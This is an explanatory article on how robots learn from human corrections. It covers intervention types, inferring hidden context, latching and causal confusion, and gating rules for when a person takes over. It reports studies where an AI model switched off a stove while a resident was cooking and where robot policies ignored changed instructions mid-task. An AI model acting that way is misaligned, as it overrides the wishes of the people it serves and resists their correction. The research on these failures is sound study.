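# Human corrections and how autonomous systems learn in unfamiliar or changing environments

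## What an intervention is and what a system must learn from it

An intervention is any act by which a person interrupts, overrides or redirects an autonomous system while it is working. The person might press a stop button, take the controls of a self-driving vehicle, push a robot's arm aside, tell the robot what to do, or answer a question it has sent. The action, push or instruction that the person supplies is the correction. An intervention can prevent harm or save a job that is going wrong. It can also provide data that helps the system do better next time, but this is harder to achieve and verify.

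Suppose a home robot has to put milk away in a kitchen it has never worked in. Nothing on the fridge door shows which side it opens from, a problem that *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tests robots on. The robot pulls at the left edge, the door stays shut, and the robot pulls at the left edge again. A person watching takes over the controls, opens the door from the right and lets the robot carry on. The robot then puts the milk away, but it may be no better prepared for the next fridge.

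### Policies, training and distribution shift

A robot's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical parameters. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large models that take camera images and a verbal instruction and output robot actions.

In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and training makes the policy more likely to choose the actions they chose. It does this by minimising the average of −log π(a | h, g) over the demonstrations, where π is the policy, a the demonstrated action, h what the robot has observed so far and g the task. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrated action. The robot tries different actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and training shifts the policy towards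 behaviour that brings more reward. This suits tasks where judging the outcome is easier than demonstrating the right action, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out in their survey *Physical AI* (2026).

Either way, the policy depends on the conditions of its training. A distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the ones in which the policy is used. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) writes that VLAs remain sensitive to lighting, to the position and shape of objects and to the wording of an instruction, and argues that more data will not remove the problem. Everyday places vary without limit and keep changing, so a robot will sooner or later encounter something its training did not cover.

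A change of home can be enough to disrupt a system's performance. In *HomeLoop* (2026), the AI model Gemma coordinated a robot and connected appliances in simulated homes. It passed 42.0% of the tasks in ten additional homes, compared with 60.3% based on its results for the same tasks in the main house. It failed forty tasks that it had passed in the main house but passed eight that it had failed there, so the new homes were not harder in every case.

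A policy also causes some of the shift itself, since a slightly wrong movement leads to a situation that no demonstrator encountered. Interventions tend to happen in such situations, so they yield on-policy data, meaning data gathered where the system's own behaviour leads it. Interactive imitation learning uses this data. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A robot first learns from demonstrations, then works in the real world while a person corrects its errors, and the corrections go back into training. The policy before this second stage is called the prior policy.

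### Three kinds of context

Whether a system should switch off a stove depends on context, which here means facts about the present situation that change what the right action is and that the system may not observe directly. Switching off an unattended stove is sensible, but in seven of the eight homes where *HomeLoop* included the relevant task, Gemma switched off the stove while a resident was cooking.

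Some of these facts concern how the environment behaves. Examples are the hinge of the fridge, the weight of a full pan and the grip of a wet floor. Gao and colleagues note that a camera image can show a cup's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. The robot may have to touch the cup, or try to handle it and fail, to learn these properties.

A system must also learn what the people present want. In *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026), a simulated robot carries an object past a wall that has a low gap and a high gap. One scripted user wants the low gap and a low drop point, another wants the high gap and a high drop point, and a third wants the robot to take the high gap slowly. Each intervenes when the robot goes against their wishes, so their corrections contradict one another even though nobody has made a mistake. A correction is evidence of what one person wants, which may differ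 from what the task requires. For example, a fourth user prefers a drop point just outside the goal area, and a robot that follows this user fails the task.

Context also includes the rules that apply at the moment. A robot that may normally cross a hallway must not cross while someone is standing there, because a rule prohibits harming people. A driver may normally use a lane, but not on a morning when a road crew has closed it. The right action can change even when the physical layout and everyone's preferences stay the same.

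How widely and how long a correction should apply depends on the kind of context. Which way a fridge door opens is specific to that fridge and will stay the same for years. A preference is specific to one person, and a temporary rule ends when the reason for it does. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend that a system store each correction with its source, its scope and the conditions under which it remains valid. This is difficult because a correction often fits several explanations. Someone who steers a robot around a rug may know that its wheels catch on the fringe, may dislike dirty tracks, or may be keeping it away from a sleeping child.

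### The forms of intervention

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers an influential way to work out what a robot can learn from an intervention, which it treats as a choice. The robot considers what else the person could have done, maps each option c to a robot motion ψ(c), and infers that the person's choice probably leads to a better motion than the alternatives. A reward function r scores each motion by how well it serves the person. The probability that the person picks option c is proportional to exp(β · r(ψ(c))), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

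A person with an emergency stop can press the button or leave it alone. Pressing it selects the robot's motion so far followed by standing still, while leaving it alone selects the motion the robot had planned. If the person presses it, the robot can infer that standing still probably scores higher than continuing as planned, but very little else. This inference also depends on a guess about which options the person had. If the robot assumes an option the person never had, it learns the wrong thing, a risk that Jeon and colleagues acknowledge.

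The other forms carry different information:

| Form | What the person supplies | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A judgement that halting is better than carrying on | Which part of the plan was wrong, and what to do instead |
| Takeover, in which the person controls the system directly for a time | A series of actions for this situation, and the moment at which the person thought help necessary | The reason for the actions, and whether they served the task or only got the system out of danger |
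| Physical push | A direction and an amount of change at one point in the motion | How much of the remaining motion should change, and whether other tasks should change too |
| Spoken instruction | A goal or a limit in words, possibly valid for many situations | The exact movement, and sometimes which object the words refer to |
| Answer to a question | A choice among the possibilities that the system raised | Everything the system did not ask about |

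A push affects the robot's motion at only a single instant, so it needs some interpretation before it is useful. In Jeon and colleagues' scheme, the robot smoothly bends its planned path through the point where the person moved it, and treats the new path as the person's choice. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) uses "correction" mainly for this kind of physical guidance. In its account, the robot uses the push to revise its estimate of what it should aim for, whereas in interactive imitation learning the human input updates the policy directly.

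Words can be more general. "Grasp the cup from the top" applies to more than one cup, and *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) has a system save such remarks in a skill file, then tests whether remarks about placing a cup also help it place a box. Answers are the only form of intervention that the system itself requests. A robot may ask only when several plans still look plausible, so the reply is short and addresses a choice the robot already faces. Remote assistance for driverless vehicles works partly this way. Staff answer the vehicle's questions or suggest a path, and the vehicle keeps driving itself.

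Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared four kinds of feedback by how many possible reward functions each one ruled out in a small artificial task. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, full demonstrations ruled out the most and emergency stops the fewest. A demonstration implies that every step in it was at least as good as all the alternatives, while a stop provides only a single comparison. With unlimited feedback, corrected motions and direct comparisons between two motions both ruled out more than demonstrations did, and stops still came last. These rankings don't account for the effort of giving feedback. Five demonstrations take a person far longer than five presses of a button, so stops may be more useful for the time they take than the rankings suggest.

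### Rescue and learning

A stop button halts the machine, and a takeover sends a person's commands to the motors. Neither changes the policy's parameters. Unless engineers have built a way for the intervention to update the parameters or a memory, the robot will pull at the left edge of the next fridge exactly as it did before. An intervention that teaches the robot nothing is still useful, since it may prevent an injury to someone's hand.

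According to Gao and colleagues, a log useful for learning separates the periods before, during and after a human takeover. It also records the action the policy proposed separately from the one the machine carried out, and notes what prompted the person to step in. Without these entries, a training program can attribute the person's skill to the robot. What the robot can learn also depends on the purpose of the intervention. When a person pulls the robot's arm back to protect a child, copying that movement doesn't teach the robot how to put a cup on a shelf. If the person then places the cup, that part does show how to recover the task.

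Four tests help distinguish a system that has learned from an intervention from one that was only rescued by it. The most basic is whether the system later does better without the person. A task completed after a takeover counts as assisted even if the robot finished it alone. Counting interventions can't replace this test, because their number can fall while failures rise, for instance when a supervisor becomes less attentive. In the fridge experiment, Torne and colleagues trained two policies on failed attempts followed by corrections. The policy with a memory of recent events passed this test by learning to switch strategy after a failed attempt, while the one without a memory kept getting stuck.

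A harder test is whether corrections improve the system more than the same amount of other data would. Almost any additional training may help, so corrections should be compared with an equal amount of ordinary demonstrations or of the robot's own trials. The comparison should count the hours people spend watching the robot. The fridge experiment does not settle this question, because both policies received the same corrections. The difference between them shows the value of memory, and ordinary demonstrations of opening the fridge might have worked just as well as the corrections.

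The next thing to measure is how the system performs in conditions where nobody corrected it. New attempts in the same kitchen, with the same objects and camera, are weak evidence of how it will perform in other kitchens. Larian and colleagues show mathematically that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the goal ambiguous. If the only rug in a house lies on the only slippery patch of floor, no number of corrections in that house will reveal which of the two the robot should avoid. The robot might learn this at once in a second house where the rug is somewhere else.

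The last test is whether the system retains its older skills. Different skills share the same parameters, so an update that improves fridge-opening can damage laundry-folding. Gao and colleagues insist on retesting the same system after successive updates, since testing separately adapted copies, each good at its own task, does not measure retention. Where several people use a robot, they would also test it with the users who gave no corrections, because one person's corrections can change how the robot behaves for others, including the user who wanted the low gap.

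### Three speeds

A correction can take effect within the task, between tasks or across a fleet of machines.

A correction made during a task changes what the policy takes into account but leaves its parameters unchanged. A spoken "move left" can alter the next movement. The policy of Torne and colleagues takes in up to 54 seconds of recent observations and keeps a written summary of events for tasks of up to fifteen minutes, so a failed pull at the door can influence the next attempt. The robot could switch sides quickly because earlier, slower training had shown it failures followed by corrections. Its memory ends with the task, and the developers leave memory that lasts for weeks or months to future work.

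Between tasks, engineers collect corrections made during use and retrain the model on them. This is a form of post-training, the further training of an already capable model. A saved skill file can also carry a correction forward without changing the model's parameters. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* points out that when a batch of corrections takes effect together after retraining, it may be unclear to the person teaching the robot which of them changed its behaviour.

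Machines in a fleet send their records to a common store, and an updated policy goes back to all of them. Gao and colleagues describe one such system, in which sixteen two-armed robots pool their own attempts and people's corrections. Each robot should switch to a new version only after a check that it suits that robot's sensors and controls, so several versions may be running at once. A correction made in one kitchen can therefore reach robots in many others. Trying the other side of a stuck door is useful in all of them, but knowing that a particular fridge opens from the right is useful only in the kitchen that has it, and that information may be out of date by the time the update arrives if the owner has replaced the fridge.

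## How corrections help a system work out hidden facts about its situation

In the fridge example, the robot's failed pull is evidence about where the hinge is. The person's choice to open the door from the right is much stronger evidence, if the person knew which way it opens. A robot can use both, but only if it distinguishes the person's actions from its own.

### The hidden-context model

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, describe this situation with a contextual decision process. Each episode, or complete attempt at a task, has a randomly drawn context c that stays fixed throughout. The context affects how the world responds to actions and which actions earn a reward. An expert sees c and acts on it, but the learner has only the history h of past situations and actions, and must infer c from it before it can act as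 the expert would.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan et al., 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice they cannot see. A policy trained on recordings of these drivers learns that fast driving goes with dry roads. If the policy starts out fast on an icy morning, it can take its own speed as a sign that there is no ice.

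The policy is reading the car's speed as if someone who knew about the ice had chosen it. In the notation of Swamy and colleagues, a learner that makes this mistake computes its belief about the context as

p(c | h) ∝ p(c) · ∏ π_E(a_i | c, s_i) · T(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, c)

where p(c) is the belief at the start, π_E(a_i | c, s_i) is the probability that the expert would choose action a_i in situation s_i, and T is the probability that the world would respond with the next situation s_{i+1}. The product runs over all past steps. The correct belief leaves out the expert's term:

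p(c | h) ∝ p(c) · ∏ T(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, c)

The learner chose its actions without seeing c, so only the world's responses to those actions provide new information about c. The actions still appear in T because the robot learns little from a door that stays shut unless it knows which edge it pulled.

The first formula works for someone watching an expert. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who knows which is which. An observer who sees the expert open box 1 can conclude that the prize is there. A program that picks a box at random and applies the same reasoning to its own pick calculates that it is certain to win, whichever box it picked, though its chance is still one half.

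### Latching

Swamy and colleagues test both formulas on a bandit, a simple game in which the player repeatedly chooses one of five arms. The same arm is correct for the whole episode. Suppose the expert picks the correct arm 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. After each pull, a signal indicates "right" or "wrong", and 30% of the signals are false. The learner starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being correct, then picks an arm at random, arm 1, and gets the signal "wrong".

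The mistaken learner gives arm 1 a weight of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and each other arm a weight of 0.025 × 0.7 = 0.0175. Scaled to add up to one, these weights give arm 1 a probability of 79%, even though the only evidence the learner received was against that arm. The correct learner uses weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which give arm 1 a probability of 10% and each of the others 23%.

The mistaken learner will probably pull arm 1 again. If it gets a second "wrong" signal, its belief in arm 1 rises to 98%. Each pull multiplies the odds of arm 1 over any other arm by 36, while each "wrong" signal divides them by only 2.3, so the learner becomes more confident in arm 1 each time it fails. Endlessly repeating a first guess in this way is called latching. A robot that keeps pulling at the wrong edge of a fridge may instead have no memory, in which case it responds the same way each time because the closed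 door looks the same.

In the experiment, both learners played 2,000 rounds per episode under many combinations of error rates. The correct learner came to match the expert except when exactly half the signals were false, which made them uninformative. The mistaken learner matched the expert under some combinations, but a slight change in either error rate could make it latch. When it latched, it found the correct arm in about one episode in five, no better than chance. It coped with a wider range of signals when the expert was less reliable, because an unreliable expert's choices are weaker evidence, so mistaking its own choices for the expert's did less harm.

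Both learners in this game had the expert's rule and the error rates built in. A neural network has to learn everything from data, but it can end up with the same fault. Vuorio and colleagues trained a network with memory on recordings of an expert playing a similar bandit, and the network's choices closely matched the mistaken formula.

Swamy and colleagues also trained policies for two simulated running robots. In one task, the expert knew the target speed, while the learner could observe only whether it was running too fast or too slow. In the other, the learner found out the target speed after 200 steps. Giving an ordinary imitation policy the last five steps of history made it perform worse in both tasks. History caused no comparable drop in performance with DAgger, a method that trains on-policy, meaning the expert labels situations the learner itself encounters. With history, the DAgger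 policy's actions eventually came closer to the expert's than they did without it. Because each method had only four training runs, the results support the claim that on-policy data makes history safe to use more strongly than the claim that history greatly improves performance.

### What a person's choice adds

Suppose the correct learner in the bandit has pulled arm 1, received the signal "wrong", and now believes in arm 2 with 23% probability. A person who can see the context c then takes over and pulls arm 2. The learner should include the expert's term in its calculation for this step, because the person's choice did depend on c. Its belief in arm 2 rises to 91% before any signal comes back.

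That figure holds when the person errs 10% of the time. If the person errs 40% of the time, the learner's belief should rise only to 64%. A learner that overestimates the person's reliability will be too confident after a single correction.

The mistaken learner learns less from the same correction because it treats its own random pull and the person's informed one as equally strong evidence. It ends up with 66% on arm 2 and still has 28% on arm 1.

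This is another reason to log who acted at every step. The same movement of a robot's arm is evidence about the context if a person made it but not if the policy did, and collecting more data won't help if the log doesn't show which of them made each movement.

Ortega and colleagues use an imagined conversation to illustrate how a system can fail to retain a correction. A customer tells a fast-food AI that the menu has tacos, the AI agrees, and when the customer asks again it goes back to cheeseburgers. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, measured a related problem in language-model agents that do household tasks in a text-based simulation. They took 100 cases in which an agent had ignored something it had just observed, and probed its belief about the relevant fact at several points. The agents had no strong belief beforehand, formed a confident and wrong one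 as soon as they acted, and on average still held it after seeing the result. When the researchers added a true description of the situation to the history, the agents' beliefs became correct and the agents succeeded more often. A spoken correction does roughly the same thing, except that a person may describe the situation wrongly.

A policy can also ignore a correction. In *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) told two such policies, π0 and π0.5, to fetch one of two identical bowls in a simulation, then told them to fetch the other instead. The policies obeyed all 80 changes made at the very start, but only two of the 80 made 15 steps later, well before the gripper had touched anything.

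Li and colleagues prove that ordinary demonstrations cannot reveal this fault. Each demonstration has a single instruction throughout, and once the arm is heading for a bowl, the images show which task is under way. A policy that ignores the instruction from then on scores exactly as well in training as one that follows it. When they trained a modified π0.5 on episodes in which the instruction changed partway, it followed 92.1% of such changes. Interventions produce such data because they interrupt a task the robot has already begun.

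### When the context can be learned

The guarantees that Swamy and colleagues prove depend on two conditions. The first is identifiability, which means that the history must contain evidence of the context. A bandit whose signal is false half the time violates this condition, because no number of pulls will reveal the correct arm. A fact that affects the expert's choice at one moment and has no other visible effect also violates it.

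The second condition is recoverability, meaning that the learner can make up for the mistakes it will make while working out the context. A wrong pull in the bandit wastes one turn, but a robot that drops a glass can't go back and try a gentler grip. Swamy and colleagues express this with a number H, a limit on the total reward lost when the expert recovers from any single mistake. For a learner trained on on-policy data, the average shortfall per step compared with the expert is eventually at most ε · H, where ε is the learner's long-run error in matching the expert, so the shortfall shrinks to zero if ε does.

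A learner trained only on recordings has a much weaker guarantee, because the limit on its shortfall adds up the errors from the whole episode, including the earliest ones. Swamy and colleagues prove that the shortfall is that large in some problems. Even the stronger guarantee concerns averages over very long episodes, so it is of little use to a robot that needs ten minutes to identify the context of a two-minute task.

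If mistakes are permanent, trial and error can't guarantee good performance. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues show this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) with a choice between two unmarked actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low. Without help, a learner can find out which is which only by trying one. They prove that a learner that can ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations can approach the mentor's average performance while asking less and less often.

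This result holds only if knowledge of one situation carries over to similar ones and the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) showed earlier that without such assumptions, a learner must either ask constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. A person's knowledge is therefore most valuable where it is dangerous for the learner to experiment.

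### Finding out without asking

Where mistakes do little harm, a robot can often learn from its own experience instead of a person's corrections. The guarantees of Swamy and colleagues also cover methods that compare the learner's own attempts in the environment with recorded demonstrations, so no expert has to be available to correct the learner.

Vuorio and colleagues built a method of this kind. The learner first explores and trains a model to infer the context from how the world responds. It then applies this model to stored demonstrations to learn what the expert does in each context. In three simulated control tasks, including a spacecraft whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, the method matched DAgger in two and came close in the third. Generative adversarial imitation learning, an established alternative, can also work in theory without asking the expert questions,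 but it beat ordinary imitation in only one of the three tasks.

This approach suits physical properties especially well. If a robot lifts an uneven bar, the way the bar tilts shows which end is heavier. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a system that predicts the outcome of each action, compares the prediction with what happened, and adjusts its estimate of the hidden property to reduce the error. The policy uses this estimate to choose the next action, and the network's parameters stay fixed. As in the correct formula, SCOUT uses the robot's actions to interpret the outcomes but does not count the actions themselves as evidence.

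SCOUT needed fewer attempts than any other method in five simulated tasks, such as sliding a brick with unknown friction. On a combined score, ordinary imitation needed about 2.7 times as many attempts as SCOUT. Nobody corrects SCOUT while it works, but its training depended on correct actions from a simulator with access to the hidden properties.

Knowing too much can also make a teacher less effective. In *Racing the Clock*, Meher, He and colleagues (2026) trained a navigation model to search simulated homes for objects. One automated teacher had the locations of all the objects and went straight to each one. Another had no information about rooms it had not entered, so it had to search. In unfamiliar homes, the model trained by the first teacher found 65.5% of the objects within 2,000 steps and the model trained by the second found 72.7%, even though the first teacher collected more objects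 than the second. Like the first teacher, people who correct robots often supply the answer without showing how to look for it.

### When more information makes a policy worse

In the hidden-context model, the learner lacks a fact that the expert has. A policy can also fail when it sees everything the expert sees, if something in view is correlated with the expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the light may learn to brake only when it is on. The policy then predicts the recorded driving almost perfectly but fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until someone brakes. This is causal confusion, in which a policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause.

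A system's history contains many such by-products, since the previous action is usually a good predictor of the next one. De Haan and colleagues cite a simulated driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others that compared a policy that saw the car's past positions with one that did not see them. The policy with past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better but drove worse. It needed 2.94 interventions on average, compared with 1.30 for the other policy, and had 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38.

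As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding out which subset leads to good behaviour. The learner can ask an expert about the situations where the subsets disagree most, or it can try the resulting policies and compare their total rewards. Both approaches worked on two simple control tasks, but trying the policies led to better final results, and on three Atari games the expert's answers did not help. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with an expert is an imperfect measure of how well a policy performs the task.

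According to Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, the best-performing robot policies still typically use only the current observation, because adding past observations often makes them worse. They attribute this to poor coverage in the training data. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and demonstrations by skilled people contain few of the mistakes that a robot will make.

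Sobol Mark and colleagues explicitly trained a policy to keep track of how many buttons of a password it had pressed. It improved at this on new demonstrations, but in its own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and its success rate from 56% to 19%. The policy did better when it received only a few key moments from the past, such as each button press, so that clumsy and smooth attempts looked alike. Recorded interventions might help in a different way, by adding histories in which something goes wrong and a person corrects it.

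Some newer models use recent history anyway. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a policy that adapts to a new robot or environment without retraining by taking in a window of its own recent observations and actions. Such a window contains the evidence needed to infer a hidden context, but also the past actions that cause latching.

### Contexts that vary within an episode

Swamy and colleagues assume that the context stays fixed during an episode. Vuorio and colleagues make the same assumption, and note that it doesn't fit a car that drives over many different stretches of road well. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) drop this assumption in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, and also allow for disturbances that even the expert can't see.

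Their example is the pricing of airline tickets. The expert knows about seasonal demand, which the data leave out. The recorded prices also reflect fluctuating operating costs, which the expert doesn't know when setting the profit margin. Each recorded action is therefore the expert's intended action plus noise:

a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + ε_t

Here u_t is the hidden fact that the expert knows at time t, and ε_t is the noise. The noise also affects later situations and can persist for several steps, so a policy that simply copies the record learns the noise along with the expert's intentions. Wind that pushes a drone while a person steers it would have a similar effect.

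Shao and colleagues assume that the noise at one moment is unrelated to the noise k or more steps earlier. History from before that point can still help to predict the present situation, but it can't contain the present noise. They therefore look for a policy π whose errors average out to zero given the older history h_{t−k}:

E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

They tested the method on a simulated ticket market and three simulated robots, each with a target speed that varied during the episode. The method came closest to the expert in all four. In the ticket market, ordinary imitation did little better than random behaviour, whether or not it used history.

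The method needs only recorded demonstrations, so it suits settings where nobody can answer questions and trials are too risky, but the upper bound on its total shortfall grows with the square of the episode's length. It also assumes that the noise is simply added to the expert's action, and someone has to choose k, usually without being able to check the choice against the data. A large k is safer but discards recent evidence. In the ticket market, where demand changed about every 30 steps, the method lost most of its advantage once k reached 20, because history that old contained very little information about current demand.

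## Deciding when a person steps in

A correction can reveal a hidden fact only if a person steps in while the fact matters. A gate is the rule or person that determines when control or a question passes to a human. A human gate is a person who watches the system and takes over when they think it necessary, whereas a system with a robot gate monitors its own work and asks for help.

### Human gates

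The original DAgger method tosses a weighted coin at every step to decide whether the expert's action or the policy's takes effect. People steer badly when a car responds to only some of their movements. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, therefore let the person take full control and keep it until they choose to hand it back:

g(x) = 1 if x is outside P, otherwise 0

Here x is the situation, P is the set of situations the person considers safe, and g = 1 means the person has control. Nobody has to write P down, and the person can judge safety from facts the policy cannot observe.

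Kelly and colleagues warn that the method does not suit tasks in which people cannot recognise danger and react quickly. It also takes up all of a person's attention. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fleet-DAgger* that human gates don't scale to large fleets, because people tire and cannot concentrate on many robots at once. An earlier experiment in *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) supports this argument. Ten people supervised three simulated robots. With a human gate, the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks per session. With the ThriftyDAgger robot gate, they completed 9.2, even though the supervisors were also playing a memory game.

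People also differ in how much trouble they tolerate before stepping in. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models this tolerance as a threshold on accumulated error, so a more tolerant person steps in later. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that people tend to step in when progress stalls.

### Signals for a robot gate

A robot gate reduces the situation to one or more numbers and compares them with thresholds. One common signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of policies trained on different samples of the same demonstrations. The policies tend to propose similar actions where the demonstrations cover a situation well, and different ones elsewhere. ThriftyDAgger calls this disagreement novelty:

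Novelty(s) = (1/d) · Σ_j Var_k[π_k(s)_j]

Here π_k(s)_j is component j of the action that policy k outputs in situation s, such as movement along one axis, and d is the number of components. The gate triggers a request for help when novelty exceeds a threshold δ.

Policies also disagree where several actions are equally good. If the demonstrations pass an obstacle on both sides, one policy may go left and another right. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) avoids this with a single diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The policy's error in predicting the noise should be low for either route and high for a plan unlike any demonstration. The gate triggers a request for help if, for K steps in a row, this error exceeds a chosen quantile of the errors on the training data. In simulation, its F1 score for predicting failures was 42.7% higher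 on average than an ensemble's. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures that were detected.

A robot can also be likely to fail in a familiar situation, for instance when it threads a ring over a peg with little room for error. ThriftyDAgger therefore adds a measure of risk, based on a value function that estimates the chance of finishing the task:

Risk(s, a) = 1 − E[γ^τ]

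Here τ is the number of steps until the robot finishes, γ is a number just below 1, and γ^τ counts as zero if the robot never finishes. The gate triggers a request for help if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. High novelty alone is enough because the risk estimate is reliable only near situations in its training data. The supervisor chooses a budget α, which sets each threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the corresponding values in situations the robot has already visited. With α = 0.01, about 1% of those situations exceed each threshold.

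On a simulated ring-threading task, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for a policy trained with a person deciding when to step in. Removing either the novelty or the risk criterion from ThriftyDAgger reduced its successes to 49. However, ThriftyDAgger collected about twice as many human actions per training episode as the other method, so some of its advantage may come from having more data.

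A gate can also measure how far the robot's situation and plan are from those in successful runs, as AutoIntervene does, or check whether the robot is still making progress. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tried a simple progress rule that alerted the supervisor when an exploring robot moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or covered no new ground in 10 seconds. They compared it with a learned gate that also factored in whether human help was likely to be useful.

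Twenty people supervised the robot while checking the objects it had detected. In ten minutes it explored 569 square metres on average without alerts, 596 with the simple rule and 678 with the learned gate. A person cannot always help a stalled robot. The learned gate sent fewer alerts than the simple rule, 10.7 compared with 17.0, and more of them led to a useful intervention.

### A gate with two thresholds

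The risk threshold for returning control to a robot needs to be lower than the threshold for calling a person. Suppose a robot loading a dishwasher estimates its risk of failure every ten seconds, and the readings are 0.5, 0.65, 0.55, 0.62, 0.4 and 0.25. With a single threshold of 0.6, the robot calls a person at 0.65, takes back control at 0.55, calls again at 0.62 and takes back control at 0.4. If it calls above 0.6 but takes back control only below 0.3, it calls once, and the person keeps control until the final reading.

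ThriftyDAgger measures the burden on the supervisor as

B = C · (L + I)

where C is the number of interventions, L the time lost in switching and I the average length of an intervention. If switching takes 30 seconds, the single threshold costs 2 × (30 + 10) = 80 seconds and the pair of thresholds costs 30 + 40 = 70. The person steers for longer but has to break off other work only once.

The upper threshold determines the balance between false alarms and misses. Suppose the robot would fail in 20 of 100 attempts without help, and a person always rescues the attempt when called. Lowering the upper threshold might change the results as follows:

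| | Call above 0.6 | Call above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 12 | 18 |
| Failures missed | 8 | 2 |
| False alarms | 4 | 24 |
| Total calls | 16 | 42 |

If each call takes one minute and each missed failure takes m minutes to deal with, the total is 16 + 8m minutes at the higher threshold and 42 + 2m at the lower one. The lower threshold is better once a failure takes more than about 4.3 minutes. If a failure means picking up a fork, the robot should call less often. If it means sweeping up glass for ten minutes, the total is 62 minutes at the lower threshold and 96 at the higher one.

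Researchers often compare gates by return on human effort (ROHE). In *Fleet-DAgger*, which introduced it, this is the fleet's total reward divided by one plus the total human time, scaled by the number of people per robot. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, use a simpler version that counts attempts:

ROHE = success rate / (1 + share of attempts with an intervention)

In the dishwasher example, a robot that calls a person above a threshold of 0.6 scores 0.92 / 1.16 = 0.79, and one with a threshold of 0.4 scores 0.98 / 1.42 = 0.69. A robot that never calls anyone scores 0.80, higher than both. The measure doesn't account for how much damage a failure does, so it isn't enough on its own to judge whether a gate is suitable for dangerous work.

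### Learning when a person would step in

Kelly and colleagues also used takeovers to set a threshold for their ensemble. They recorded its disagreement each time a person took control and averaged the last quarter of the records. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, go further and train a function to imitate the person's decision to intervene. Their method, AIM, starts with two runs in which an expert acts as the gate. It then trains a function Q(s, a) towards these values:

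- −1 for an action that the expert took
- +1 for an action that the current policy proposes in the same situation, if its squared distance from the expert's action exceeds a tolerance ε

Another training term carries high Q values back to earlier situations, so the gate can call the expert before a mistake happens. The gate calls the expert when Q(s, a) > β, where β is the 95th percentile of Q over situations the policy has visited. It returns control to the policy once the policy's proposed action is within the tolerance. AIM keeps updating Q and β during training. As the policy comes to match the expert, fewer of its actions count as +1 and the gate calls the expert less often.

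Cai and colleagues tested AIM in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic, allowing each method 2,000 steps of expert attention. The policy trained with AIM succeeded on 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger, 60% for an ensemble gate and 61% for HG-DAgger. The expert succeeded on 84%. In one case, the ensemble gate did not ask for help when the car ahead turned suddenly, because the ensemble's disagreement stayed below the threshold. In another, it asked for help on a curve that the policy could handle.

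The expert in these tests was a neural network, and in the opening runs it intervened whenever its action differed enough from the policy's. AIM assumes that experts follow this rule, so the tests favour AIM. A person may instead let a robot take an unusual route that works, or step in because the robot is slow.

### Comparing the plan with past successes

Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, give the gate a memory of successful runs, containing the camera images at each moment and the actions that followed. The gate finds the 16 entries whose images best match the current ones, judging each entry by its worst-matching camera. From these it picks the three whose actions are closest to the robot's plan. Their average visual similarity is the support score s, and their average distance from the plan is the action risk r, which the gate also averages over recent checks. On a two-armed robot,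 both scores come from the arm whose plan matches worse. The plan passes if

s ≥ θ_s and r ≤ θ_r

The thresholds are the 5th percentile of s and the 95th percentile of r on six successful demonstrations that the policy did not train on. The system runs five checks per second and gives the operator control after two failures in a row. The policy gets control back after two successful checks under stricter limits, the 30th percentile of s and the 70th percentile of r.

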